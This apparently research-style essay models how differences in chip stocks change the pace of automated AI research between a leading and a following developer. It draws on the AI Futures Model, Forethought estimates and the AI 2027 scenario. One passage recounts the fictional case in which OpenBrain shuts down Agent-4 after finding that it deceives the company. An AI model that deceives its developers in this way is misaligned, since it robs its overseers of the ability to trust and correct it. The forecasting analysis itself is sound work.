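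The same reasoning applies to the whole research budget. If a developer does its research at the lowest possible cost, the share of the budget it spends on an input equals that input's elasticity. For example, a developer that spends 5% of its research budget on running AI researchers is acting as if 10% more of them would raise research effort by about 0.5%. This share reflects the developer's belief about their value, which may be wrong.

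Laboratories' budgets could therefore show how much a leader expects to gain from extra copies. But Cunningham and colleagues found no data on inference compute, and they ask laboratories to publish what they spend on it.

That spending also bears on whether progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research effort by more than 15%. Anthropic's models have gained 16 points since early 2025, so the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported, even if accurate, would be about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet, but they expect the effect of each point to grow.

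They also propose a way to estimate this effect from spending:

percentage gain in research effort per point = γ × (share of research spending that goes to inference) × 100

Here γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies, and it is estimated at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, a developer would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if γ is 0.3, and practically all of it if γ is 0.15.

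Dean's allocation for late 2027 is far below that. Even leaving out human salaries, AI researchers get only 15% of the compute split between them and experiments, which gives a gain of 2% to 5% per point. Yet AI 2027 describes explosive progress at that time. The formula is probably too pessimistic here. Its value for γ combines two older studies of different tasks and models, and the formula leaves out how better software reduces the compute needed to run existing models. But if the formula were roughly right, scarce experiments would hold back the explosion that Dean describes.

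### Equal stocks, unequal workforces

Two developers with the same number of chips can have very different research workforces. Suppose each has a million H100-equivalents and they use the same model:

| Use of chips, H100-equivalents | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| Training runs and data | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| Experiments | 255,000 | 300,000 |
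| Running AI researchers | 45,000 | 300,000 |

Developer B has almost seven times as many AI researchers as Developer A but only about twice the research input, with exponents of 0.7 for experiments and 0.3 for researchers. Nearly all of B's advantage in research input comes from using 600,000 chips for researchers and experiments, compared with A's 300,000. If A also used 600,000 chips and kept its split of 85% for experiments and 15% for researchers, it would match B's research input with less than a third as many researchers.

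Total chips are therefore only a proxy for the size of the workforce, which is itself only a proxy for the pace of research. A better comparison would include how many chips each developer has left after serving customers and training new models, and how it divides them between AI researchers and experiments. Outsiders can roughly estimate how many chips are left, but not how they are divided.

The chips that A uses for other purposes also help its research later. Its larger training budget may give it a better model, which can be worth more than extra copies of the old one. Serving customers brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Some chips can both serve customers and do research, since customer demand varies over the day. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to a source quoted in *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026).

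A developer can also rent its chips to a rival. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which develops its own models, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. The rent could pay for more chips later, but in the meantime Anthropic and Google can use the rented chips to run their own AI researchers and experiments.

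## How much slower would a developer with fewer chips progress?

Suppose AI does all the research, and a leader has three times as many chips as a follower. Both use the same model and software and divide their chips the same way, so the leader runs three times as many copies of the model and has three times the compute for experiments. In the standard formula for combining researchers and experiment compute, the leader has exactly three times the research input, even if extra researchers can hardly make up for a shortage of experiment compute.

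### Scarce experiments slow both developers

The formula that Forethought applies to AI research has constant returns to scale, meaning that multiplying every input by some number multiplies the output by the same number. If *E* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour and both grow *k*-fold, then

[*w* × (*kE*)^ρ + (1 − *w*) × (*kL*)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = *k* × [*w* × *E*^ρ + (1 − *w*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

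The *k* factors out for any value of ρ, which measures how easily researchers and experiments replace each other. Estimates of ρ vary widely, but the comparison between rivals doesn't depend on it. The best split of chips between researchers and experiments is also the same for both rivals.

For example, suppose the two developers start with equally large human staffs. Automation then gives the follower research labour worth 100 times its staff, and the leader, with three times the chips, labour worth 300 times its staff. With *w* at 0.5 and the follower's original inputs set to 1, the formula gives these results:

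| ρ | Leader's pace relative to the follower's, before automation | Follower's speed-up from automation | Leader's speed-up from automation | Leader's relative pace after automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 times | 10 times | 17 times | 3 times |
| −0.5 | 1.6 times | 3.3 times | 6.2 times | 3 times |
| −1 | 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 4.0 times | 3 times |

In the last row, experiments are so hard to replace that automation only doubles the follower's pace. It still quadruples the leader's, because the leader previously had too few people to make full use of its extra chips. Scarce experiments limit how much automation speeds up both developers, but they don't close the gap, because the leader's maximum pace is three times the follower's.

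This holds only if both developers benefit equally from new methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a tenfold gap in chips stays tenfold if a new method helps both sides equally, so a developer with few chips needs methods that help it more than they help its rivals. Davidson notes that some methods instead favor developers with more chips, because the benefits grow with the size of the training run.

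### Human work and crowding

With more chips, a developer can run more copies of its AI and more experiments. If people still have to do some of the work, multiplying the chips multiplies only part of the research input, because it doesn't add people.

The effect is large even when little human work remains. Take a leader with ten times the follower's chips and an equally large human staff. Suppose the follower's AI labour is worth ten times that staff and the leader's is worth a hundred times. With Tadepalli's formula for combining human and AI tasks, and Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, the leader's advantage is as follows:

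| Share of research tasks AI can do | Leader's pace relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 times |
| Half | 3.2 times |
| Nine tenths | 7.7 times |
| All | 10 times |

Automating the first half of the tasks hardly changes the leader's advantage, because its extra AI copies mostly wait for people to do the rest. The advantage grows mostly as the automated share rises from half to nine tenths. A leader could therefore see little relative benefit from its chips for years, then pull ahead quickly once its AI takes over most of the remaining work, provided that the copies don't hinder each other.

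Adding more research input in parallel probably brings diminishing returns to some extent, which would shrink the ratio between the two developers' rates of progress. A parallelization exponent below 1 represents this effect. If AI does all the research tasks, a leader with ten times the follower's research input progresses 6.3 times as fast with an exponent of 0.8 and 3.2 times as fast with an exponent of 0.5, instead of ten times as fast. If AI does nine tenths of the tasks, an exponent of 0.8 cuts the leader's advantage from 7.7 times the follower's pace to 5.1 times.

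These ratios describe how fast each developer improves its software. To turn better software into a better model, a developer also has to train that model, and the follower has fewer chips for training too.

### A tenth of the chips

The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind AI 2027, can include all three uses of research compute: experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. In simulations with a modified version, a developer loses nine tenths of its chips for each use during a takeoff, the period of rapid progress expected once AI automates its own development. The rest of the takeoff is then about six times slower in the median simulation, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

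The comparison is between a developer that keeps all its research compute and the same developer with only a tenth of it. Both cases start from the same model, and the amount of compute then stays fixed. The case with a tenth of the compute matches a follower that has just caught up with the leader, or stolen the leader's weights, but has only a tenth of its chips.

The simulations measure capability by cumulative effective training compute. Each year adds the computation used for training, multiplied by that year's software efficiency. A better algorithm makes future training more effective but doesn't improve models that have already finished training, so the developer has to use computation to train with it before seeing any benefit.

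Several other models of AI progress, including Davidson's from 2023, instead multiply all past training computation by today's software efficiency. If a developer suddenly lost nine tenths of its chips, dividing the accumulated total by ten would exaggerate the slowdown, because the developer's best model would instantly become worse even though the developer still had the weights. Leaving the total unchanged would understate the slowdown, because every new algorithm would improve years of old training without any new computation, and the developer's pace would fall by only about half or less.

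To illustrate the modified version, suppose a developer has accumulated 100 units of effective training compute and is adding 100 a year, a growth rate of 100%. After the cut, it adds only 10 a year, so growth falls to 10%. But its software keeps improving, and once efficiency has doubled, the same chips add 20 units a year. The growth rate drops tenfold at first, then partly recovers until effective compute grows at the same rate as software efficiency.

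The cut also slows the research that improves the software. In the model, roughly,

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ (research compute)^*a* ÷ (software efficiency)^*b*

Here *a* is the elasticity of research effort to compute. If *a* is 0.5, a developer with a tenth of the chips has 3.2 times less research effort. The other exponent, *b*, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the effort needed for the next 1% improvement.

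From these assumptions one can derive how many times slower the follower is, *N*, when it has *k* times fewer chips. The derivation compares the two developers at the moment when each reaches a given level of capability:

1. With *k* times fewer chips, the follower puts in *k*^*a* times less research effort.
2. Once the pace has settled, effective compute and software efficiency grow at the same rate. That rate equals yearly training computation times software efficiency, divided by the effective compute accumulated so far.
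3. The accumulated total is the same for both, since they are at the same level of capability. The follower's training computation is *k* times smaller, while its growth rate is only *N* times smaller. Its software must therefore be *k*/*N* times as efficient as the leader's was at that level.
4. Because the follower has already used up more of the easy ideas, its next improvement is (*k*/*N*)^*b* times as hard.
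5. Multiplying the two effects gives *N* = *k*^*a* × (*k*/*N*)^*b*. Solving for *N* gives

*N* = *k*^((*a* + *b*)/(1 + *b*))

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, a tenfold cut in chips makes progress 10^0.75, or about 5.6, times slower. Lost research effort accounts for a factor of 3.2. The remaining factor of 1.8 arises because the follower needs better software to make up for its smaller training runs, and better software is harder to improve.

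The formula gives sensible results at the extremes. When *b* is close to zero, ideas don't get harder to find, and only the loss of research effort matters. When *b* is very large, software hardly improves regardless of effort, so progress depends on training chips and the slowdown approaches tenfold. If *a* is 1, the slowdown is exactly tenfold for every *b*, matching the result for constant returns to scale.

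The follower therefore avoids the full tenfold slowdown only because compute has diminishing returns for research in the AI Futures Model. In the model's standard settings, ten times the experiment compute yields about 2.5 times the research effort, so *a* is roughly 0.4. AI labour matters less and less during the simulated takeoff because a shortage of experiments limits research. If more copies and more experiments together brought nearly proportional gains, the slowdown would be closer to tenfold.

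Forethought's estimate of 1.2 doublings of software for each doubling of research input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, offers a rough check. In the notation used here, the number of doublings is *a*/*b* when chips supply all the research input. A tenfold cut then slows progress by these factors:

| Elasticity of research effort to compute (*a*) | 3.6 doublings | 1.2 doublings | 0.4 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
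| 0.5 | 3.6 times | 4.4 times | 6.0 times |
| 0.8 | 6.9 times | 7.6 times | 8.6 times |

The table covers almost the same range as the simulations, from 3.6 to 8.6. The agreement is only weak support, because both calculations use the same kind of equation and neither measures *a*. The AI Futures Model's value comes from polling AI researchers, whose guesses vary widely. Most of the uncertainty in the simulations, however, comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

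The timing of the cut makes less difference. With the other settings at their medians, the slowdown ranges from about 5.2 to 6 depending on how capable the AI is when the developer loses the chips. If the cut comes two years before AI can do all of a developer's coding, the median slowdown is about 5.

Some of the simplifications probably understate the follower's slowdown. The simulations treat all training as one continuous run, but real developers sometimes start again from scratch, for instance to change a model's architecture. Rebuilding the accumulated total takes much longer with a tenth of the chips, so the true slowdown could be somewhat more than sixfold.

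Another simplification in the derivation overstates the follower's slowdown. It treats the follower's better software only as a sign that the easy ideas are gone, but better software would also let each chip run more copies and more experiments. If research effort rose with software efficiency as it does with chips, the slowdown in the worked example would be about 4.6 instead of 5.6.

A recent estimate also gives reason to doubt the AI Futures Model's settings. Using METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI now makes progress at the company about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. If the model undervalued AI labour, it probably also underestimates how much losing nine tenths of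 the AI researchers would slow progress. But Lifland and colleagues reached no strong conclusion about what went wrong.

### From research speed to better models

In Parrack's comparison of an American and a Chinese laboratory, 3.5 times the chips gives 1.9 times the research speed. This implies that speed scales with the number of chips to the power of 0.51, compared with 0.78 if a tenfold cut in chips causes a sixfold slowdown. The lower exponent looks much more favourable to the follower, since a leader with ten times the chips would be only 3.3 times as fast.

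The two figures measure different things. Parrack compares research speed at equal capability and attributes the leader's advantage to having more AI researchers and running more experiments in parallel. The AI Futures Model compares the time needed to move from one capability level to the next, including the time spent training better models and working through harder ideas. Parrack's exponent therefore corresponds to *a*, the first step of the derivation.

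Putting 0.51 into the full formula, with *b* set to 1, makes the follower's progress 2.6 times slower when the leader has 3.5 times as many chips. Using the exponent of 0.78 directly gives almost the same answer. A laboratory like Parrack's Chinese one could therefore do research about half as fast as the leader but need more than two and a half times as long to make the same progress. The larger figure matters more for rivals who care about how capable their models are.

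Parrack suggests that American laboratories could match China's research speed with a fraction of their chips, or use twice as much research compute as China and extend their lead. At an exponent of 0.51, doubling compute makes research only 1.4 times as fast, which is a small advantage if rivals can also copy results.

Leaders also lose time to setbacks that none of these formulas include. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A leader that is 2.6 times as fast as its follower but loses two months a year to such setbacks would still be about 2.2 times as fast on average.

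The same formula can roughly estimate the effect of a limit on research compute. In an illustrative breakdown by Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64% of its chips to develop more capable models. Cutting that to their proposed 15% is a 4.3-fold reduction. With *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 1, this would make progress about three times slower, so six months of progress would take a year and a half. This is in line with the one-year delay they estimate, if an intelligence explosion would otherwise come within months.

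### Twice as fast, but how far ahead?

Some forecasters expect progress to be almost proportional to compute once AI does all the research. With their exponent of 0.9, ten times the chips would make progress about eight times as fast. A rough calculation supports this view. Three times the chips would allow three times the training compute, which would produce better AI researchers and so double the pace. Running more copies of them could raise the total speedup to threefold.

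In the AI Futures Model, a developer with a tenth as many chips would progress six times slower, rather than eight. The difference between these estimates is modest for a rival, which would be far slower under either. How far ahead the leader gets also depends on whether progress on a fixed stock of chips speeds up or slows down.

If progress slows because good ideas are running out, a leader with twice the follower's speed might end up only slightly ahead. For example, the leader might make ten years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, in six months, while the follower takes twelve. If the leader then makes only one more year's worth in the next six months, at the end of the year it will be only about a tenth further on than the follower.

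If progress speeds up, the same twofold advantage can leave the follower far behind. Suppose the leader's first doubling of software efficiency takes three months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, so the whole series takes six months. The follower needs six months for its first doubling alone, and by then the leader has completed the whole series.

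Forethought very roughly guesses that after full automation, software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching effective limits, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress. A leader that reached those limits would have to wait for more chips to make further progress, while the follower's software could catch up. The follower would still have fewer chips to run its software on, and the leader would have had months or years to use its advantage.

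Having more chips shortens every doubling, but it doesn't determine whether each doubling is shorter than the last. If progress would otherwise fade, a chip stock that grows by a steady percentage each year keeps it going, which changes the comparison between rivals, but doesn't produce self-sustaining acceleration.

### When both developers keep adding chips

If automated research improves AI over several years instead of a few months, the growth of each developer's chip stock matters as much as its size.

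Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the case in which compute limits everything. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The horizon depends on effective training compute. With *A* for software efficiency and *E* for experiment compute, algorithms improve according to

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

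The assumption that experiment compute is the only input to this research is a strong one. It means that extra researchers, whether people or AI, add nothing, and it rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that rate. If algorithms improved faster than this for a while, new ideas would become harder to find faster than the extra experiments could offset, and growth would slow again. In the basic model, training compute grows in step with experiment compute, so the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast, the logarithm of the time horizon also grows half as fast.

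This implies that a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would eventually progress as fast as the leader, not six times slower, if the follower's chip stock grows at the same percentage rate. It would follow the same path, delayed by the time its stock takes to grow tenfold.

| Growth of both developers' chip stocks | Delay with 3.5 times fewer chips | Delay with 10 times fewer chips |
|---|---|---|
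| Fourfold a year | 11 months | 20 months |
| Twofold a year | 22 months | 40 months |

Fourfold a year is about OpenAI's recent growth rate. If growth slows, the same gap in chips causes a longer delay, because the follower takes longer to reach the leader's present stock. All these estimates assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models. Models in the same family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. In both families, the time horizon rose with compute along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, and the slopes were similar. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. The test covers only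 the step from compute to capability, so it provides no evidence that experiments are all that matters for better algorithms.

They also used the model to project what would happen under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that complete them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. Those dates now look too late because they extrapolate from a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, and it has been doubling faster since. The proportional link between compute growth and progress doesn't depend on the dates.

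Adding human researchers to the model weakens that link. Suppose researchers and experiments contribute equally to research, λ/β is 1, and the number of researchers has been growing as fast as compute. If compute growth halves while the number of researchers keeps growing at the old rate, progress slows by three eighths instead of a half. When the researchers are AI, their number also depends on chips, so slower chip growth slows the growth of both inputs.

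The assumption that labour adds nothing also fits poorly with the calculation by Lifland and colleagues. If AI labour has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, compute can't be the only input that matters. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* allows for AI labour but still assumes that the supply of chips grows steadily and that progress does not accelerate by itself.

In this calculation, the research workforce before automation grows at a rate *g*L, which is as fast as a company can add people. After automation it grows faster, at γ × *g*C, where *g*C is the growth rate of compute and γ measures how much more productive AI researchers become with more training compute. The labour share of software research determines how much this faster growth speeds up software progress.

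The other effect is feedback, since better software makes better AI researchers. It multiplies the pace by

1 / (1 − *r*)

where *r* measures how strongly improvements in AI researchers lead to further improvements. If *r* is 0.5, feedback doubles the pace, and if *r* is 0.8, it makes progress five times as fast. At 1 or above the formula no longer applies, because progress would accelerate by itself. With Davidson's quick best guesses, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software used to account for half of AI progress and growing compute for the other half, total progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast.

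This speed-up depends on how fast a developer's chip stock grows, so a follower with fewer chips could get the full speed-up once it has automated its research. It would stay the same number of months behind, but the gap in capability would grow. A follower 20 months behind would lag by about as much progress as used to take three and a half years.

A follower that can't get any more chips is much worse off. In one run of the AI Futures Model, experiment and training compute stop growing at the start of 2027, and AI that can do all of a developer's coding arrives in 2039 instead of 2030, making the wait about four times as long. When growth stops at the start of 2029 instead, that milestone arrives in March 2031, about a year late, but the takeoff that follows still lasts about four years instead of one and a third. This run predates METR's findings at Anthropic, so its dates are probably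 too late, but it clearly shows that a later stop delays the milestone much less. The developer keeps every chip it already has, and the lack of new ones slows its research only gradually.

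## How do published scenarios set the speeds of leaders and followers?

A forecaster describing a race between AI developers has to decide how many chips each one has, how good its AI researchers are and how much it learns from its rivals. The most detailed published scenarios come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its best-known scenario, the group partly calculated the leader's speed but seems to have set the follower's by judgment.

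### What the multiplier measures

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company in the lead, and DeepCent, its main Chinese rival. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

In the scenario, the progress multiplier is how many times faster a developer improves its algorithms with AI's help than without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier includes every delay, such as waiting for experiments to finish. But it covers only algorithms, which the authors credit with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its usual pace, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress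 about five times as fast.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, which can do all the coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | 50 |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000 |

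A high multiplier speeds up a developer's research, but how far the developer gets also depends on when the ideas run out. Suppose human researchers would halve the cost of training a given model every year, but would run out of ideas after five to ten halvings. With a multiplier of 100, each halving would take less than four days, and the ideas would run out within weeks.

### Where the leader's numbers come from

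Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, explain how they chose the multipliers. They estimated one for each of four milestones: 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for a superintelligence. (The scenario itself uses 4 for the first.)

Chips enter through the definitions. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when it can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as the best human, on about 5% of its compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland then ask how much faster such a workforce would make progress. Their main estimate multiplies four factors:

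1. If everyone worked 30 times as fast, each researcher would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a tenfold cut in compute slows research to 40% of its pace, which implies 22% for a 30-fold cut. Thirty times 22% is about 7.
2. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress another 3 times as fast. This figure comes from brainstorming about what the extra researchers could do.
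3. Making every researcher as good as the company's best adds a factor of 2.5. This comes from the survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites.
4. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, which roughly halves the result.

The product is 26. The 40% guess in the first step started from a poll of six AI safety researchers. Their median answer was 60%, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered because work on the most advanced models needs more compute.

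As a check, Kokotajlo and Lifland took Forethought's interviews with five AI company researchers, adjusted the answers to cover only software and better researchers, and got a multiplier of 24. Its agreement with their first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because both include the same factor of 2.5. They also tried a third method, listing the ways AI researchers could save time and compute, which gave 417. They set that result aside because it felt too high. But they used the same kind of list to get the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder, and they concede that this counts against the lower figure too.

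The larger multipliers are extrapolated from differences between human researchers. Survey respondents guessed that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers chose experiments as well as its best one does, instead of its median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent researcher as two of these median-to-best gaps above the best human. Two gaps give a factor of about 10, which brings the multiplier to 250. They then apply another factor of 8, which they call a rough estimate, to reach 2,000.

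To get dates, they estimate how long humans alone would need to reach the next milestone and divide by the multiplier as it rises. They estimate that humans would take 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years. With AI doing the work, their median estimate for this step is about four months. Professional forecasters they consulted expected it to take a year.

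A common objection is that the multipliers can't be high because AI can't speed up some work, such as gathering human data. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better judgment can make the slow steps matter less. An AI that chose experiments ten times as valuable would make progress ten times as fast, even if each experiment took as long as before. This is sound in principle, but it means the high multipliers depend on AI becoming far better than people at choosing experiments. They guess that there is room for at least a thousandfold improvement, but nobody has measured it.

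Their multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, but they say they put little effort into that estimate. At some point AI would make discoveries that humans never could, and the ratio would then be meaningless. In December 2025 they added a note that the whole forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

### A follower with half the chips

In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government then begins to merge the country's AI projects around DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time. DeepCent needs about a month to run the model efficiently on its mixture of older, smuggled and domestic chips.

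AI 2027 describes a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China. By August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute and China has 10%, almost all of it working for DeepCent. DeepCent is two months behind and moves at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". Its AI multiplies the speed of its research progress by 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain.

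AI 2027 shows no calculation of these speeds from DeepCent's chips. Half the chips would mean half the pace only if speed were proportional to chips, which Kokotajlo and Lifland do not assume for the leader. Their guess about a tenfold cut in compute implies that research with half the compute would go at 76% of the pace.

DeepCent's multiplier of 10 in August may have a simpler origin. DeepCent is then two months behind OpenBrain, which reached 10 in June. AI 2027 could have set the delay first and then given DeepCent the multiplier OpenBrain had two months earlier.

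The pace and the delay are consistent with each other. Suppose the theft in mid-February brought DeepCent level with OpenBrain, and DeepCent then moved at half OpenBrain's pace. If OpenBrain's multiplier rose smoothly between the published values, DeepCent would be where OpenBrain had been about seven weeks earlier by mid-August.

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure every company's multiplier against the same baseline, OpenBrain's human staff and chips, because a company could otherwise raise its multiplier by firing people. Adding chips would also raise it, since AI researchers can make better use of them than people can. The multiplier therefore measures how good a company's AI is, not how fast the company moves. DeepCent's AI would make a company with OpenBrain's chips ten times as fast, but DeepCent has only half as many chips. Combining the two companies' multipliers with the 76% estimate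 puts DeepCent at about 30% of OpenBrain's pace, not half.

The second ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* also has multipliers that don't follow from chip counts. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 after finding out that it is deceiving the company. The safer replacement has a multiplier of only 20, compared with Agent-4's 70, and DeepCent starts to catch up. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the American government closes rival projects and sells most of their chips to OpenBrain, whose share of world compute rises to 50%, five times China's. Even so, by December 2027 the two companies' AIs are about equally capable. In February 2028, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 200 and DeepCent has 150.

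OpenBrain's multiplier was 2.5 times DeepCent's when it had twice the chips, but only 1.3 times DeepCent's when it had five times the chips. These numbers are reasonable as measures of AI quality, because OpenBrain had only just regained the lead. AI 2027 does credit OpenBrain's chips with that recovery, arguing that brilliant human researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips but no longer can when AI does all the research on both sides.

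### The shares behind the story

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends the view that DeepCent would stay three to six months behind through 2028. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had about 15%. Among individual developers, Google had about 15%, OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had barely 1%.

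The authors then assume that China gathers two thirds of its chips into one national project, which gives that project 10% of world compute. They expect the leading American company to have 15% to 20%. The fivefold American advantage between countries therefore shrinks to 1.5 to 2 times between projects. This smaller gap depends more on politics than on chip production, because if China left its chips spread among many companies, the American leader's advantage over each would be far larger.

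The scenario's notes suggest a slightly larger gap. In August 2027, DeepCent uses 75% of China's compute, with 60% in its main data centre and 15% elsewhere. Since China's share is 10%, DeepCent's is 7.5%, and OpenBrain would have about 2.7 times as many chips.

Some readers objected that China could make up for this with talent. The authors replied that in their forecast, a talent pool 1,000 times larger makes progress only 25 times faster, so a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers".

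Their own estimates don't support this. If 30 times as many researchers make progress 3 times as fast, a power law implies that two to four times as many would make it 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. By their guess about compute, 1.5 to 2 times the chips makes research only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. While people still do the research, more talent could cancel out the American advantage. Their argument works better after full automation, when the number of human researchers no longer matters.

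### From chips to speed in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier forecasts with a single simulation, which it describes in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Here chips affect speed directly. The model follows one developer through a repeating cycle:

1. As AI takes over more of the coding, the developer can set up experiments faster. Its experiment compute limits how many it can run.
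2. Research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much each experiment is worth.
3. The number of experiments and their value together give the research effort. More effort improves the software, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find.
4. Better software and more training compute produce AI with better coding skills and better taste, which goes into the next round.

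A shortage of experiment compute limits the gains from better coding but not from better research taste, because a developer with better taste learns more from the same experiments. In the fastest simulations, improving taste alone makes each doubling of capability quicker than the last. This happens if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

The authors warn that data support only some of their input values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The dates for automated coding start from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. The value of extra experiment compute comes from polls of AI researchers. The authors use AI's progress on various other measures to estimate how fast taste improves.

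The authors also adjust the model's results by hand. The simulations in Lifland's version gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of fully automated coding. Lifland raised this to 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy, and because developers might turn to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on how fast takeoff happens than on when it begins.

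One can simulate a rival by running the model again with the rival's chips and starting software. The simulations in which a tenfold cut in chips makes progress about six times slower are effectively a comparison of this kind. But because the two runs are separate, they show only how far apart the developers would get if neither could copy the other's methods, hire its staff or steal its weights.

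### Revisions, and a first test

In May 2025, Lifland had already moved the expected dates somewhat later in an update to the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*. That July the group reported that its changes had made the median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. The new model then put fully automated coding three to five years later than the old one had. With median settings, the date was 2032 instead of 2027 or 2028. It moved mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

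Later evidence from Anthropic counts against that change. In 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.7. If software improvements had previously supplied half of that progress, they would have to come about 2.4 times as fast to produce this speedup. *AI 2027* set OpenBrain's multiplier at 2 to 3 around the start of 2027, so its early numbers look more accurate than the more cautious ones that replaced them.

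However, this is only one company, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. A good match at multipliers of 2 or 3 is also weak evidence for multipliers of 50 or 2,000, because the early multipliers describe AI that helps people do research, while the later ones depend on how much better than people AI can become at choosing experiments.

### One race by two methods

Suppose a follower has just stolen the leader's model, so both start with the same one, but the leader has twice as many chips. DeepCent is in roughly this position after the theft.

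Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess in the *Takeoff Forecast* is that a tenth of the compute leaves research at 40% of its pace. In the AI Futures Model, a tenth of the chips makes progress about six times slower. If a power law connects chips and speed in each case, the leader's advantage is as follows:

| Method | Leader's relative pace with twice the chips | Time the follower needs for the leader's six months of progress | Leader's relative pace with five times the chips |
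|---|---|---|---|
| Guess in the *Takeoff Forecast* | 1.3 times | 8 months | 1.9 times |
| AI Futures Model | 1.7 times | 10 months | 3.5 times |
| Pace stated in *AI 2027* | 2 times | 12 months | not stated |

The guess in the *Takeoff Forecast* gives a smaller advantage because it counts only the effect of giving the same researchers less compute. The AI Futures Model also accounts for the follower having fewer AI researchers and smaller training runs, so its figure suits this race better.

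*AI 2027* has DeepCent progress at half OpenBrain's pace, which is slower than either method implies. But DeepCent has worse chips as well as fewer of them. If it can use only three quarters of China's compute, OpenBrain has 2.7 times as many chips, and the AI Futures Model, a later model by the same authors, makes OpenBrain 2.1 times as fast. *AI 2027* appears to have set the pace by hand, but it is close to what the later model implies.

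### A secret project with few chips

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI down so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The agreement would fail if one side secretly kept going at full speed, so the plan depends on a shortage of chips to keep any secret project from getting far.

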